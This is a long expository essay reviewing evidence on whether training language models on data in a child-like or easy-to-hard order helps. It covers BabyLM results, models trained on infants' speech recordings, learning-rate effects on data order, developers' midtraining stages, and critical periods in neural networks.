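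Contextualizer, an entry by Xiao and colleagues that the organisers count among the curricula, won the track with the loosest rules. But it worked through one source at a time and put the sources in a new random order on every pass, which is not much like the order of a child's input. It also combined pieces of text from different contexts to make new training examples. Repeating this 40 times produced as many examples as a collection of 4 billion words would have, and it worked better than 40 passes through the same examples.

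The highest scores came from changes to the network. ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both stricter tracks. Each of its layers receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, rather than just the output of the previous layer as in an ordinary transformer. It also includes several improvements from an existing design called LTG-BERT. The overall score in the table combines tests of grammar, language understanding, and whether a model relies on grammatical rules rather than superficial ones.

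| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 0.50 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 0.66 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 0.71 |

The comparison with Llama 2, a large model that Meta released in 2023, is not quite fair, because the small models had extra training for the language-understanding tasks and Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. Part of the gap between ELC-BERT and the baselines also came from more training rather than the network's design. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes through the 100-million-word collection and more than 2,000 through the smaller one, while the baselines made 20. The organisers concede that no child learns this way. They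 still think the design mattered a lot, because the winners' own comparison models did well too.

The first round therefore gives more support to claim (c), that the learner matters, than to claim (b), that the order matters, although ELC-BERT's design didn't mature during training. The growing memory limit that Mita and colleagues tested comes closer to what (c) describes. Feng and colleagues also point out that the teams that tried curricula ordered text by stand-ins for difficulty, such as sentence length, rather than by the age at which a child would hear it. But if easy-to-hard order greatly helped language learning, the 13 teams should have found a benefit more often than they did.

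### Eight models, each with one child's speech

CHILDES combines recordings of many children, each recorded for a few hours at a time, so sorting it by age doesn't reproduce any one child's history. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) describes much denser recordings from a group at Princeton University. Their First 1,000 Days project recorded 15 American families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day until the child was nearly three. The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight children, using speech recorded near that child. *Science* has since published the study, according to a Russian news report, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

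The recordings also help settle how much speech children hear. The BabyLM organisers worked from an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. One of the Princeton children, whom the researchers call Coral, had about 10 million words a year spoken around her. At that rate a child would reach 50 million by age five, which matches the figure in *A retrospective analysis*. The higher count includes all speech near the child, not only what people said to her.

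The models learned from sound, without text or a list of words. In each model, an encoder turned the sound into a sequence of 20-millisecond units, chosen from 512 types that it developed by itself. A decoder then learned to predict the next unit from the ones before it. The researchers trained both parts on one day of speech at a time, in the order of the child's life. A simulated day had 2 hours of speech in early infancy, rising to 8 hours by 14 months. At the end of each week, they tested the model on speech from the following week.

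Coral's model learned words poorly when it trained on each day's amount of speech only once, and even five exposures were too few. The researchers therefore added replay at the end of each simulated day, training the model again on samples of earlier speech, with recent days more likely to appear than distant ones. Learning improved until the daily total reached 25 to 30 exposures, then improved little beyond that. With replay, Coral's model developed units that matched 38 of the 39 English speech sounds, or phonemes, by about 15 months, and learned thousands of words by 24 months. The other seven models learned between 36 and 38 phonemes each.

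The amount of speech also mattered. With 30 per cent of each day's speech, Coral's model learned only 80 of the 649 words on a standard checklist, and with 10 per cent it learned none.

At first sight this is a model that went through infancy in stages, first sounds and then words, at the pace of a real child. On average, the models reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the children. But the researchers built a good deal of this result into the design:

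- They held back the decoder's learning early on, because they judged that a learner needs stable sounds before it can learn words. Phonemes therefore came first partly by design, as they acknowledge.
- They adjusted three settings for each child. One depended on the age at which the child understood 50 words, and another on the age at which the child knew half the checklist. They chose the amount of replay that made the model's progress fit the child's best. A close match in timing is then not surprising. The models matched the steepness of the children's learning curves only partly, and this was a more independent test.
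- Parents reported which words their children understood only until 16 months. The researchers estimated the later part of each curve by extending it mathematically.

A model also "learned" a word in a narrower sense than a child does. A word counted as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds on 15 occasions, but the model had no way to connect "cup" with a cup. To remove background noise, the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud in a mixture of eight women's voices. The synthetic speech lost the original speakers' tone and rhythm, including the sing-song of child-directed speech.

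The study shows that a network can learn sounds and words from speech in something close to a child's order, given enough replay. It doesn't show that the order helped, because the preprint doesn't report a model trained on the same speech in shuffled order. Such a model might have done as well or better, and might have needed less replay.

### Why a lived order can hurt a network

Developers shuffle training text to keep models from forgetting, which is a reason to expect that a shuffled version of a child's input would work well. A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that improves its performance on current examples can worsen its performance on earlier ones. If the input stays in the order the child experienced it, the earlier kinds of examples may not recur to correct the weights.

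A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that it has to decide whether to call an animal "doggie". The first input is 1 if the animal has four legs, and the second is 1 if it barks. The network's answer is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For a dog, both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 1. For a cat, only the first input is 1 and the answer should be 0. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 give the right answer for both animals, so the network has the capacity to learn them. Now suppose we train it first on the dog and then on the cat, each time until it makes no errors on that animal.

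| Training so far | w₁ (four legs) | w₂ (barks) | Answer for dog | Answer for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog, then cat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog, cat, then dog again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Dog, cat, dog, then cat again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A network trained only on a dog gives equal weight to the legs and the bark. Training it on a cat then removes the weight on legs, and the network loses half of what it had learned about dogs. Each further round of training on the dog and then the cat halves the remaining error. If every batch includes both animals from the start, the network moves directly toward the correct weights. Replay works because it makes training in sequence more like training on a mixture.

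When the Princeton models were trained with 25 exposures a day, 24 of every 25 hours of speech they received were replay. New speech arrived in chronological order, but most of the training speech was a mixture of old speech weighted towards recent days.

Raviv and colleagues compare this replay with theories in which the sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences to stabilise them and keep new learning from interfering with old. The comparison is reasonable in principle, but the quantities are very different. By 14 months, a simulated day contained 8 hours of new speech and 192 hours of replay, more than any infant could replay in a night at normal speed.

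The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preventing forgetting. By the researchers' formula, the number of weight changes is proportional to the number of exposures, so a model with one exposure had about a twenty-fifth of the training of a model with 25. Some of the improvement could be due to repetition alone, since networks trained on small shuffled collections also need many passes. An experiment could separate the two effects by repeating each day's speech 25 times without going back to earlier days, and comparing the result with replay of the same length.

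Forgetting also complicates the result for CHILDES. The model that trained on the youngest children's conversations first made ten passes through them and then never trained on them again. The randomly ordered model was less exposed to forgetting because its buckets resembled one another. Forgetting could therefore have cancelled out a small benefit from starting with simpler speech. The comparison with the reversed order is fairer, because forgetting should affect both models, and the child's order did no better there. However, the reversed model trained on the simplest speech last, which may have helped it on a test designed for child-directed language.

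What children hear is less strictly ordered than the training data in these experiments. Parents of a five-year-old still say "where's your shoe?", and families read the same picture book for months. In the curricula that Bengio and colleagues defined, easy examples also stay in the mixture after harder ones arrive. A better test of claim (b) would add harder conversations while keeping the early ones, and compare the result with a shuffled run in which each conversation appears as often as it does in the staged run. Otherwise the staged run would repeat the easy material more, and any gain could come from the repetition rather than the order.

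### Seeing, touching and being answered

A critic can accept all this and reply that the missing stages don't consist of text. An infant spends most of a year looking, grasping and being picked up before saying a word. If later language depends on that experience, no ordering of transcripts will supply it, and we should expect the results that Feng and colleagues found.

Video can supply some of what infants get from looking. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the camera captured about 1 per cent of the waking hours of the child, Sam, and the researchers paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people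 said around him. Training made the network's representations of words and images more similar when they occurred at the same time, and less similar when they did not.

The words often didn't match the picture. In one frame Sam looks at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string." Even so, the network learned to match many words to the objects they name. Some psychologists have argued that children must be born with knowledge of how language works, because any word could mean so many things. For this part of language, a fairly general learning method and a little of one child's experience were enough to learn a good deal. But matching "ball" to a ball is a small part of knowing a language. The result also doesn't show that seeing the ball would have helped the network learn grammar, or that seeing Sam's life in order helped it.

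Later work has been less encouraging. Researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure built a test, EgoBabyVLM, based on about 1,000 hours of head-camera video from babies and young children. According to the Turkish news report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* from DonanımHaber, models that combine vision and language did worse than expected on this footage, which is much messier than the curated images they usually work with. The researchers suspect that babies have other ways of learning quickly from little information.

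Michael Frank, who worked on both EgoBabyVLM and the CHILDES experiments, takes the result to mean that language data alone are not enough for humanlike learning. That may be true, but the models in this test also had the video, so if they still fall short, the lack of a child's view can't be the whole explanation. The result better fits his earlier conclusion that children get more out of what they receive. DonanımHaber reports that his group has since tried a different type of model on the same kind of data and that it was better at learning about causes and how objects move, which also suggests that the difference lies in the learner.

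The BabyLM entries give a similar impression. One track allowed teams to add images, sound or other data to the text. Warstadt and colleagues expected it to be popular, but few teams tried it, and the additions did not reliably help. One system with images did slightly better than the baselines on the smaller collection, and pretraining on music brought minor gains on a few tests. These few, mostly experimental entries show that current methods make poor use of such data at this scale, but they provide little evidence about whether the senses matter to a child.

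There is better evidence that models trained only on text have a weaker grasp of the parts of a word's meaning that involve the senses and the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. People had rated the words on qualities such as how pleasant or arousing they are, how strongly they involve each sense, and how much they involve actions with parts of the body. The models agreed with people most on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less on sensory qualities, and least on bodily action. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

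We would expect this pattern if the gap came from a lack of bodily experience, which is a more specific explanation than the general complaint that models lack foundations. The pattern also limits that complaint, because the models recovered a large part of what people know about words without any bodily experience. The ratings measure how a model describes a concept, which may differ from how well it uses the concept. The comparison also doesn't test when the missing experience would have to come, so images that arrived late in training might close the visual part of the gap as well as images that arrived early.

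Infants also get responses when they babble or ask for something. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that programmes to improve how caregivers talk to children help the children's language, so conversation matters to human learners. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes an attempt to give a small model something similar by training it only on dialogue, then training it further with methods meant to make its replies more communicative. The model became good at recognising which reply fits a conversation, but it did worse than usual on most of the standard BabyLM tests. Further training with rewards had mixed effects and sometimes did harm, although training on pairs of better and worse replies improved the model's choice of replies.

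This counts against the idea that a little simulated interaction would give a model what it lacks. But it doesn't test what interaction does for a child, because a reward is a single score for a finished reply, whereas a parent responds to what the child seems to want, looks at the same object and supplies the missing word. Byrnes's objection about motives applies to this model and to the network trained on Sam's head-camera videos, which could not choose where to look the way Sam could.

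The Princeton group plans to add more of this missing experience, starting with gestures and facial expressions, Кузнецова–Фантони reports. Raviv and colleagues also propose an agent that acts in its surroundings and learns from the consequences. Such an agent would partly determine the order of its own experience, as a child does. Researchers could then record what it encountered, shuffle the record, and train a second model on it. If the first model learned more, the advantage could come from the order or from having chosen it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a third model on the same record in its original order, without giving it any choice.

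## Does the order of data matter in large-scale pretraining?

Small models did not measurably improve when trained on conversations in the order a child hears them. With larger models and ordinary web text, some orders beat shuffling, but the gains are a few per cent at most and depend heavily on a training setting unrelated to the text's difficulty. Developers of large models also change the data during pretraining, putting the cleanest and most specialised text last, but this order does not resemble the way children are brought up.

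### An early negative result

In *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, Campos (2021) trained ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, on two collections of Wikipedia articles, with about 2.5 million and 104 million tokens. He scored the difficulty of each sample by its length, the rarity of its words or word sequences, the variety of its parts of speech, or the depth of its grammatical structure. ELMo trained only on samples below a difficulty limit, which rose during training. For comparison, Campos also did runs with difficulty assigned at random and runs of the same software with no limit.

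He then tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks scored from 0 to 1. With the smaller collection, ordinary shuffled training scored 0.59, and nearly all the runs with the new software scored between 0.61 and 0.63. But training with random difficulty ratings scored 0.61 and training with no limit scored 0.62, so the easy-to-hard order can't have contributed much. With the larger collection, shuffled training scored 0.67, and the runs with the new software scored between 0.64 and 0.66. Campos found no compelling evidence that curricula improve pretraining.

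But the experiment was not a fair test. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. On the larger collection, shuffled training reached a perplexity of 36, and no curriculum got below 1,000. On the smaller one, shuffled training reached 151, and the run without a difficulty limit reached 770. That run had no curriculum, so much of the gap must have come from the new software, which drew samples at random with replacement instead of working through the whole collection. Campos suspected that his settings for the difficulty limit were also poor, but trying others would have cost too much.

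### Two hundred models in order of difficulty

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 200 models, most with half a billion weights, each on 10 billion tokens of English web text. It ranked the text by six measures of difficulty and scored each model by its average on eight benchmarks of common sense, reading and general knowledge. The table gives the most favourable result for each measure among runs that followed a curriculum throughout.

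| Measure | What it captures | Most favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | How far software can shrink the text | Matched shuffled training's best score in 42% fewer steps |
| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | Matched it in 32% fewer steps |
| Number of tokens | Length of the text | Matched it in 30% fewer steps |
| Fertility | Tokens per word | Came within 0.5% of it in 45% fewer steps |
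| Flesch Reading Ease | Length of words and sentences | Finished 1.6% higher |
| Perplexity | How badly an existing model predicts the text | Gained early, then lost ground |

The researchers tried three kinds of schedule. In the first, they sorted the collection from easy to hard. In the second, they divided it into ten groups of increasing difficulty and sampled text at random within each group, spending either equal time on every group or more time on the easy or hard ones. The third, an interleaved schedule, went from easy to hard within each billion tokens, so the model kept returning to easy text.

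With strict sorting, most of the advantage came in the first 4 billion tokens. By the end, the sorted models were level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead. Some other schedules kept a lead, such as the interleaved schedule based on compression ratio, which scored 2.2 per cent higher than shuffled training. The abstract's claim of 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps is therefore mainly about speed, and its upper end comes from runs that had not quite reached the best shuffled score.

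Using a curriculum only as a warm-up produced a larger gain. The researchers trained a model on 10 billion tokens sorted by lexical diversity, then on another 10 billion in random order. It finished 2.6 per cent above a model trained on shuffled text throughout, or 3.5 per cent above if the second part started from the best checkpoint of the first. The lead was about 3.1 points when they extended that run to 100 billion tokens. A model with 3 billion weights gained 2.0 per cent from a similar warm-up.

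Zhang and colleagues also checked whether these gains came from the choice of text. A model that peaks before the end of its curriculum has not yet seen the hardest text, which may be bad text. They shuffled the data that three such models had seen before their peaks and trained new models on it. The new models beat those trained on ordinary shuffled data but did not beat those trained on ordered data. So part of the benefit came from leaving text out, and the rest came from the order.

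This is the best evidence that order can help in pretraining, but the half-billion-weight models were weak. In a check on different hardware, one scored 19 per cent on a science test whose questions mostly have four options and 49 per cent on a test with two options, so guessing would have done at least as well. The researchers also chose the warm-up settings because these had already done well on the same benchmarks, though when they repeated six of the best settings, the gains held on average.

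The result for Flesch Reading Ease is odd, because models trained in that order started badly and improved steadily to the end. Higher Flesch scores mean easier text, and the researchers describe sorting by score from low to high, so unless they reversed the scale, those models trained on the hardest text first.

The gains may also shrink as models grow. Theory on network size suggests this, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that data order affected training stability less in larger Pythia models.

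### Why text at the end of training counts for less

Gradient descent changes the weights after each batch by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights, gₜ is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction from that batch, and ηₜ is the learning rate. Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it for much of the run. Each batch is a small sample, so its correction is partly noise, and smaller steps towards the end let the noise average out. This saves a great deal of training. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, lowered the rate all the way to zero for a model with 610 million weights. It reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per weight than the same model did after 200 tokens per weight when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak.

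When the learning rate falls during training, late text changes the weights less. If the rate follows a cosine curve, a common choice, from 0.003 to 0.00001, the first tenth of training accounts for about 20 per cent of the summed learning rate, the middle tenth for 10 per cent, and the last tenth for 0.2 per cent. This does no harm when the data are shuffled, because every tenth contains the same mixture, but if the data are sorted, the kind of text that comes last counts for almost nothing.

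Late text also has an advantage, because less training follows that could overwrite what the model learned from it. The best position balances the two effects. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by retraining models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. When the learning rate fell in steps, the best position could be well before the end.

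Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens that were either shuffled or sorted from lowest quality to highest. With a constant learning rate, the sorted data clearly gave a lower loss. This advantage shrank as the learning rate decayed further or for longer, until it was negligible.

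They instead kept the learning rate high and reduced the noise by averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by quality | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then falls steeply | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

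Sorting and averaging together gained only 0.39 points over the best ordinary recipe, which was shuffled data with a steep fall in the learning rate. The best results came from combining sorting and averaging with a milder fall, to about a third of the peak. Luo and colleagues report that this beat shuffled data with standard decay by 1.64 points, but not all of that gain came from the order of the data. In their table, changing the learning-rate schedule for shuffled data from a cosine curve to a late, steep fall gained 1.43 points, more than sorting gained under any schedule.

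Sorting text by quality is also different from sorting it by difficulty. The scoring software compared the text with instructions written for chatbots and with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model therefore trained on the worst web pages first and the clearest explanations last. If this order helps, it does so for a different reason than the critics have in mind.

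Luo and colleagues list Zhang and colleagues' study among those held back by a falling learning rate, but Zhang and colleagues report using a fixed rate. A fixed rate favours sorted data and makes the shuffled model weaker than one a developer would normally train. Nobody has shown that the 3.5 per cent gain would hold against a shuffled model trained with a well-chosen learning-rate decay.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) reports a cleaner test. Researchers trained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text, changing only the timing of the mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, the model predicted mathematics best if the mathematical text came earlier, mixed with web text, but when the rate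 stayed constant, it did best with all the mathematical text at the end. The same reversal appeared in a second type of network.

In these experiments, order seems to matter mainly because it determines how strongly each text affects the final weights. If the reason were that mathematics needs a foundation of general text, the best order should not reverse when the learning rate changes. But every model had already trained on a large amount of general text, so the study can't show what would happen if the mathematics came first.

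The practical advice is to keep the learning rate high after the specialised data are added. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate began to fall, the best choice was to lower it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the training that remained after the mathematics data were added. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the learning rate. Adding curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling along a cosine curve.

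Developers may eventually stop lowering the learning rate during pretraining, and the best order of data might then change again. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning if the rate had stayed constant in pretraining.

### The order that developers already use

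Commercial developers change the mixture of data during pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three parts in the training of Meta's 405-billion-weight model: initial pretraining, training on longer passages, and a final part called annealing. During the first part, Meta raised the share of mathematics and of languages other than English, added more recent web pages towards the end, and cut back sources that turned out to be of lower quality.

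Ai2 publishes far more about its models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how OLMo 2 was trained in two stages. The first used about 90 to 95 per cent of the computing, and over 95 per cent of its data came from the web. The second, called midtraining, used the best web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, questions with answers, and much synthetic mathematics, while the learning rate fell to zero. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a third stage for the next generation, in which the model trains on long documents to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

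| Model | Main pretraining | Midtraining | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion tokens | Three runs of 50 billion, averaged | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | Three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | As for 13B | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | Up to 5.9 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | Two runs of 100 billion, merged | 100 billion |

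These short final parts can have large effects. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that a final part with more mathematics raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 8.4 to 23.5 per cent. *GroverGPT* (2025) reports second-hand that annealing on only 40 million tokens improved the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 by 24.0 per cent on school word problems and 6.4 per cent on competition problems.

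Such before-and-after figures don't measure the effect of order. The Lucie developers added new maths datasets in the last part of training, so their model improved at maths partly because it had more maths to train on. To isolate the effect of order, they would have needed to train a second model with the same texts spread evenly through the run, as the October 2026 study did with a much smaller model.

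The most careful developers divide pretraining into stages and care which data comes last. Supporters of staged training might find this encouraging, but the developers' reasons have little to do with child development. Good text is scarce, so they put it last, when the model is least likely to forget it. They also use midtraining to repair particular weaknesses, which Walsh and colleagues describe as patching deficiencies. Ettinger and colleagues chose their later data to strengthen abilities that post-training relies on, such as reasoning and following instructions.

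The resulting order is often the reverse of a child's, which goes from narrow and simple to broad and difficult. OLMo 2 began with nearly everything, including research papers and computer-readable proofs, and ended with a narrower selection. About 60 per cent of the mathematical text that Ai2 collected for midtraining was a synthetic set modelled on grade-school word problems, so the model practised school arithmetic most intensively after trillions of tokens of other text.

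Ai2 ran midtraining several times for each OLMo 2 model, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the resulting weights instead of looking for the best order. This makes sense if the exact order of texts is a source of random variation, but it would be strange if each text prepared the model for the next.

The move to longer passages resembles child development more closely. Llama 3 started with passages of 4,096 tokens and soon moved to 8,192, and Olmo 3 left its long documents until last. This is similar to the growing memory in Elman's and Mita's experiments, and so to claim (c). But the networks in those experiments began with a memory of only a few words, which couldn't hold many sentences in full, whereas 4,096 tokens is several pages. Developers also have practical reasons to postpone long passages, since Meta made the early change to keep training stable, and long passages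 take a lot of computation to process.

### Easy first or hard first in fine-tuning

Easy-to-hard order is more common in post-training, where developers work with limited sets of problems whose difficulty they can grade. Both studies in this section concern fine-tuning models that had already been pretrained, so the results are evidence about how to teach a trained model a task, not about how to pretrain one.

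Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on mathematical problems. They ordered the problems by five measures, including the problem's difficulty, how poorly the model predicted the text, and the model's confidence in its answer. Whether easy-first or hard-first order worked better depended on the model's ability and the complexity of the task. A problem that is hard for a weak model may be routine for a strong one, so a fixed order can't suit both.

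Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic mathematics problems and programming tasks. One training schedule went from easy to hard, one drew examples from all difficulty levels at random, and a third followed the easy-to-hard order but replaced half of the examples with random ones.

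| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | **20.5%** | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | **39.0%** | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | **60.7%** |

To see why the tasks differ, Ding and Ye asked how training on one level of difficulty affects the loss on another. Let gᵢ be the gradient for level i and gⱼ the gradient for level j. A small step on examples from level j changes the loss on level i by about

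ΔLᵢ ≈ −η gᵢ·gⱼ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on level i falls, and if they point in opposing directions, it rises. Dividing by the effect of training on level i itself gives what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)

For example, if a model has two weights and its gradients are (2, 0) for easy puzzles and (1, 3) for hard ones, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. So a step on hard puzzles improves performance on easy ones half as much as a step on easy puzzles would.

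In Sudoku, the ratio from the hardest level to the easier ones was consistently high, so the model kept its earlier skill while it practised hard puzzles. In mathematics and programming, the ratio was much lower, so a model that had moved on to the hardest problems needed to revisit the easy ones, which a strict curriculum doesn't allow. Ding and Ye then used the ratio to adjust the mixture during training. This method beat all three fixed schedules, scoring 23.1 per cent on Sudoku, 42.8 on mathematics and 61.9 on programming.

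Three tasks are limited evidence for a general theory, but Ding and Ye's explanation differs from the usual argument for stages. That argument holds that a curriculum works because easy material prepares the learner for hard material. Ding and Ye instead attribute its success to practice on hard material, which preserves what the learner already knows about easy material. When practice fails to do this, the learner forgets what it learned earlier, as did the networks that trained on a child's speech one day at a time.

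### What current abilities show

A good deal of evidence now counts against the claim that shuffled pretraining leaves a model unable to do adult intellectual work. In December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 published test results for their own models and those of other developers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 32B scored 78.8 per cent in Ai2's independent test. Ai2's own Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 per cent, which outsiders can check because Ai2 released the weights, data and code. Both are medium-sized models, and the leading models of 2026 are considerably more capable.

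Ai2's previous model of the same size, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.9 per cent on the same contest. Ai2 began training both models on trillions of tokens of mixed text, mostly from the web, with no stage resembling childhood. The improvement must therefore have come from other changes, such as training the newer model to work through a problem before answering, and did not require a childlike order of pretraining.

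This argument is weaker for the most capable models, because laboratories do not publish the order of their training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that even the leading models with public weights are released without their pretraining or midtraining data. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that some laboratory sorts its text by difficulty without disclosing it. This makes Ai2's models better evidence on this point than more capable models.

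High scores also don't show whether a model trained in stages would have done even better. The controlled comparisons so far suggest a difference of a few per cent at most, but the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

A critic can also reply that contest problems are too familiar in format to reveal a missing foundation, which would show up on unfamiliar problems. Results from the same set of tests give this some support. Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 per cent on IFEval, an established test of following precise instructions, but 37.3 per cent on IFBench, which uses less familiar kinds of instruction. Olmo 3.1 Think fell much less, from 93.8 to 68.1 per cent. Ai2 helped to create IFBench, which may have given its Olmo model an advantage, and IFBench may be harder than IFEval. Still, the size of the drop varies widely among models that all begin with broad web text, so something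 other than the lack of a childhood stage must explain much of the weakness.

The criticism about efficiency is much stronger. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens come to about 5.3 trillion words, assuming the same ratio of words to tokens as in OLMo 2's data. That is roughly 100,000 times the 50 million words a child hears by the age of five.

But changing the order of the data has not closed much of the gap between the number of words models and children need either. If the largest saving Zhang and colleagues report, 45 per cent, applied to all of Olmo 3's pretraining, the model would still need more than 50,000 times as many words as the child. Bergsma and colleagues saved 60 per cent of the training data by changing the learning rate alone. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think came close to Qwen 3's results with about a sixth of the training tokens and without a childlike order.

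## Can later training make up for what was missing early?

Shuffled pretraining does lasting harm only if later training can't make up for what was missing early, as happens after a critical period closes. Researchers have found critical periods in image networks, but they found none in language models learning a second language until they made the models harder to change.

### Networks that started with blurred pictures

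A cataract in infancy can leave an eye with poor vision even after surgeons remove it, and the loss is worse if the cataract came early or stayed long. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imposed a similar early impairment on networks learning to sort small pictures, 32 pixels on each side, into ten categories. For an initial period, the researchers blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained every network on the sharp pictures for the same 160 epochs, or passes through the data, so the blurred training was extra.

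If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up making many more errors than one trained only on sharp pictures, up to three times as many. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. Kittens with one eye covered at different ages show a similar pattern.

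The falling learning rate does not fully explain this. It fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so it was only 16 per cent of its starting value when sharp pictures replaced blurred ones after 60 epochs. But a critical period also appeared when the researchers kept the rate constant, although it lasted longer. It also appeared in other types of network, and adding layers made the damage worse.

Some drastic changes did no lasting harm. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled category labels soon recovered once the researchers corrected the data. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some harm, but much less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues argue that blurred pictures teach the network, wrongly, that pictures have no fine structure. They compare the noise result with animals raised in the dark, which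 are less severely affected than animals raised in the light but deprived of normal vision.

### What Fisher information adds

To explain why the network can't recover, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which is how strongly a network's output depends on small changes to its weights. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the change in the network's predicted probabilities is roughly proportional to

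Fδ²

where F is the Fisher information of that weight. A weight with an F of 100 therefore affects the output a hundred times as much as a weight with an F of 1, for the same small change. The researchers treat F as a measure of how strong a connection is in practice.

The total rose steeply at first, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. The harm done by a period of blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms its important connections early, then discards redundant ones and loses much of its ability to reorganise.

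Measurements of individual layers fit this account. In a network trained on sharp pictures, the middle layers had the most Fisher information. Blur removes the details that those layers would process, so a network trained on blurred pictures until epoch 100 relied on its upper layers instead, and continued to do so after the pictures became sharp. When the researchers removed the blur earlier, the network partly reorganised. These measurements are good evidence that the damage is visible inside the network, but weaker evidence of its cause, because the researchers observed Fisher information and sensitivity rising and falling together without changing one to see whether the other followed.

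### Competition between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto blurred the input to one of two pathways in an ordinary image network and found lasting effects on what the network learned (*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, 2022). They then found critical periods in the simple kind of network that Saxe and colleagues had analysed (*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, 2023). In a linear network, researchers can calculate why critical periods occur.

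Suppose two pathways, like two eyes, add their outputs together. Let a and b be the amounts of some pattern that each has learned, and let s be the pattern's strength in the data. If all the layers in a pathway start with equal weights, its learning follows

da/dt = (D/τ) · a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − a − b)

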